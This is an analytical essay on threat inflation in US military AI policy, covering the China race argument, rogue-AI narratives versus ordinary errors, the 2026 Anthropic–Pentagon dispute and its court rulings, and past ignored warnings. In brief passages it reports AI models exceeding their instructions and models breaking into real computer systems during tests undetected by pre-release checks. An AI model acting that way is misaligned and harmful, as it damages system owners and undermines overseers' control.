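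Legislators have resisted the security argument, which Abiri also calls "nearly irresistible". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which its supporters presented as necessary to stay ahead of China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of how people would use them, and a year later he signed a milder safety law. The race with China is one of several arguments in these disputes. Its effect is easier to see in the White House, where David Sacks cited a new Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as proof that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety.

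Asking only whether arms makers gain from alarm would leave out most of the people in this debate. People who warn about AI's dangers have interests too. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funds *Transformer*, has also paid for work at RAND and at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and has supported fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and has used the language of the race to argue for them. Critics of hype also have interests. Scholars who study present harms compete with safety researchers for grants and public attention, and a journalist can build a following by debunking.

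### Do stories about rogue AI hide ordinary mistakes?

In September 2026 the journalist Sam Biddle argued in *The Intercept* that talk of rogue AI hides the military's own errors. People who imagine a machine with a will of its own may forget to ask who bought it, who gave it the data and who approved the attack.

The strike on the school in Minab shows why this is plausible. If the leaked findings are right, the cause was an outdated database entry, not an AI turning against its operators. Yet one article about the war had a headline saying AI had "betrayed" it, which makes the software sound responsible. Commanders and suppliers both benefit when an institution's failure to update its records is blamed on a mysterious technology.

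Still, the excuse did not stop reporters from finding out about the database, and the senators who asked for investigations of Minab and the Chinese ship incident wrote about verification and human responsibility. The evidence that AI models sometimes exceed their instructions also comes from real incidents, and investigating those does not rule out investigating bad records.

Academics have made a broader version of Biddle's charge. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the idea that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They found many bold claims with little support, and few authors who considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They conclude that such speculation hinders the regulation of existing harms.

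Their criticism of the papers may well be right, but a review of papers about extinction cannot show what regulators neglected because of them. One of their own examples is evidence against such neglect. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of a "risk of extinction from AI" in September 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act. Most of the act deals with ordinary uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It does leave a large gap by exempting military systems, but that is because European governments wanted to keep control of defence, which had little to do with fear of extinction.

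Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea directly in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. All then rated how much different dangers worried them.

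Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants in the study more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. The study was preregistered, so the researchers are unlikely to have picked a convenient result afterwards, and it had enough participants to detect a large distraction effect.

The result counts against the claim that frightening stories make people worry less about other dangers, but it is much weaker evidence about defence ministries. A person answering a survey can worry about two things as easily as one, but an official who assigns six of ten investigators to superintelligence has only four left for old database entries. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, whereas an official may hear the same warning from colleagues, suppliers and ministers for years. Biddle's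 charge is about how institutions use limited staff and time, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

The available signs do not suggest that the Pentagon has devoted many resources to the threat of rogue AI. The threat is absent from the January memo, and Congress's AGI committee is small. If officials have been drawn away from dull work such as correcting records and testing software, the wish to move fast is a more likely cause than fear of rogue AI.

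### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic combined all of these arguments. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive hacking.

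In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

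Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but would not let a supplier hold a veto. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply essential goods. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon made the designation formal in the following days.

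One serious argument for the Pentagon's position was that a commander in the middle of a war needs to know that the software will keep working. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The Pentagon was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood.

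The officials' claim that Anthropic was a danger to national security itself looks like threat inflation. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as essential to the country's defence and as a risk to it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and that Anthropic had no secret access to models already in military systems. The company's restrictions existed only on paper, since it could not monitor or block the Pentagon's use of Claude. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

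A second court reached a different result under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 25 September federal appeals judges in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers anyone who can manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the military wants. It did not think Anthropic was a saboteur, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the judges reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one for ever.

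This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the January memo. If a supplier could slip an unwanted change into a new version, the Pentagon has a strong reason to test every version before relying on it. But Hegseth wants new versions ready within 30 days and lists tests among the things that may be slowing him down. Excluding one supplier does not solve the problem, because every other company also trains its own models.

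The ban was still in force in late November. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported in early September that the administration was divided over it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

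The timing suggests that the dispute over lethal autonomy may have crowded out discussion of decision support, meaning software that summarises reports or suggests targets for an officer to approve. For weeks, officials and journalists argued about whether Claude might one day run weapons without human control, while nobody was arguing about decision support, which was already in use. The United States began bombing Iran the day after the president's order, and its planners used Claude, through Maven, to work through intelligence. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions applied to this kind of use.

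Anthropic and the Pentagon had no reason to argue about decision support, since the company was selling it and the Pentagon wanted more of it. Half of their dispute concerned surveillance rather than autonomous weapons. The publicity also probably made more people aware of Claude's role in Maven. The focus on autonomy could have crowded out decision support only if someone had been ready to propose rules for decision support and then dropped them, and no such proposal has come to light.

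The dispute may do more harm to future scrutiny. An Anthropic executive is known to have asked only once how a contractor had used Claude in an operation, and a senior official cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier that notices officers accepting faulty recommendations too readily now has a good commercial reason to keep quiet.

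### The cost of ignoring a sound warning

Armed forces have also suffered when they did not act on warnings. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were destroying their lighter ones. Officials in the United States set the request aside, and the Pentagon did not buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. Its inspector general found in 2008 that the department had known before the war began about the danger and about vehicles that offered protection.

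Although the officials who delayed were wrong about the threat, those who eventually bought mine-resistant vehicles may have overpaid. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later compared casualties in different units and found that replacing the lightest vehicles with moderately armoured ones had saved lives, but that moving to the much more expensive mine-resistant type had made little further difference.

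The case of small drones is similar. In 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, called them the most worrying tactical development since the roadside bomb. The Pentagon then spent money on defences but did not solve the problem, and in January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Anyone who had dismissed McKenzie's warning as hype in 2021 would have had no reason to try to solve the problem.

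The word "hype" is especially risky because it usually describes a speaker or a mood, while the danger depends on the specific claim. Altman's story about a Chinese Manhattan Project appears to have been wrong, but Chinese companies did become strong competitors. JASON's scientists had good reasons in 2017 to advise only modest spending on general AI. Nine years later the Pentagon was using a general-purpose model in a war, even though it had just banned the company that made it, because no other model was ready on its classified networks. More spending in 2017 might not have prevented that, since private companies invested far more than any research office could have. But if officials had taken the possibility of general AI seriously, they might at least have arranged for a second supplier.

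In January, Hegseth judged imperfect alignment a smaller risk than delay, rather than dismissing it as hype. By the end of the summer, models from several companies had broken into real computer systems during tests, and Anthropic had found that its own pre-release checks had missed the problem. These events do not prove his judgment wrong for every use, but they are a good reason to reconsider it for each use separately.

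Some preparations, such as a second supplier, a small committee, or a few exercises without AI, cost little enough to make before anyone knows whether a warning is sound. Expertise takes longer to acquire. The Pentagon can cancel a 30-day deadline in an afternoon, but if it discovers that it needs the 48 people it removed from its testing office, it cannot replace them within a week.
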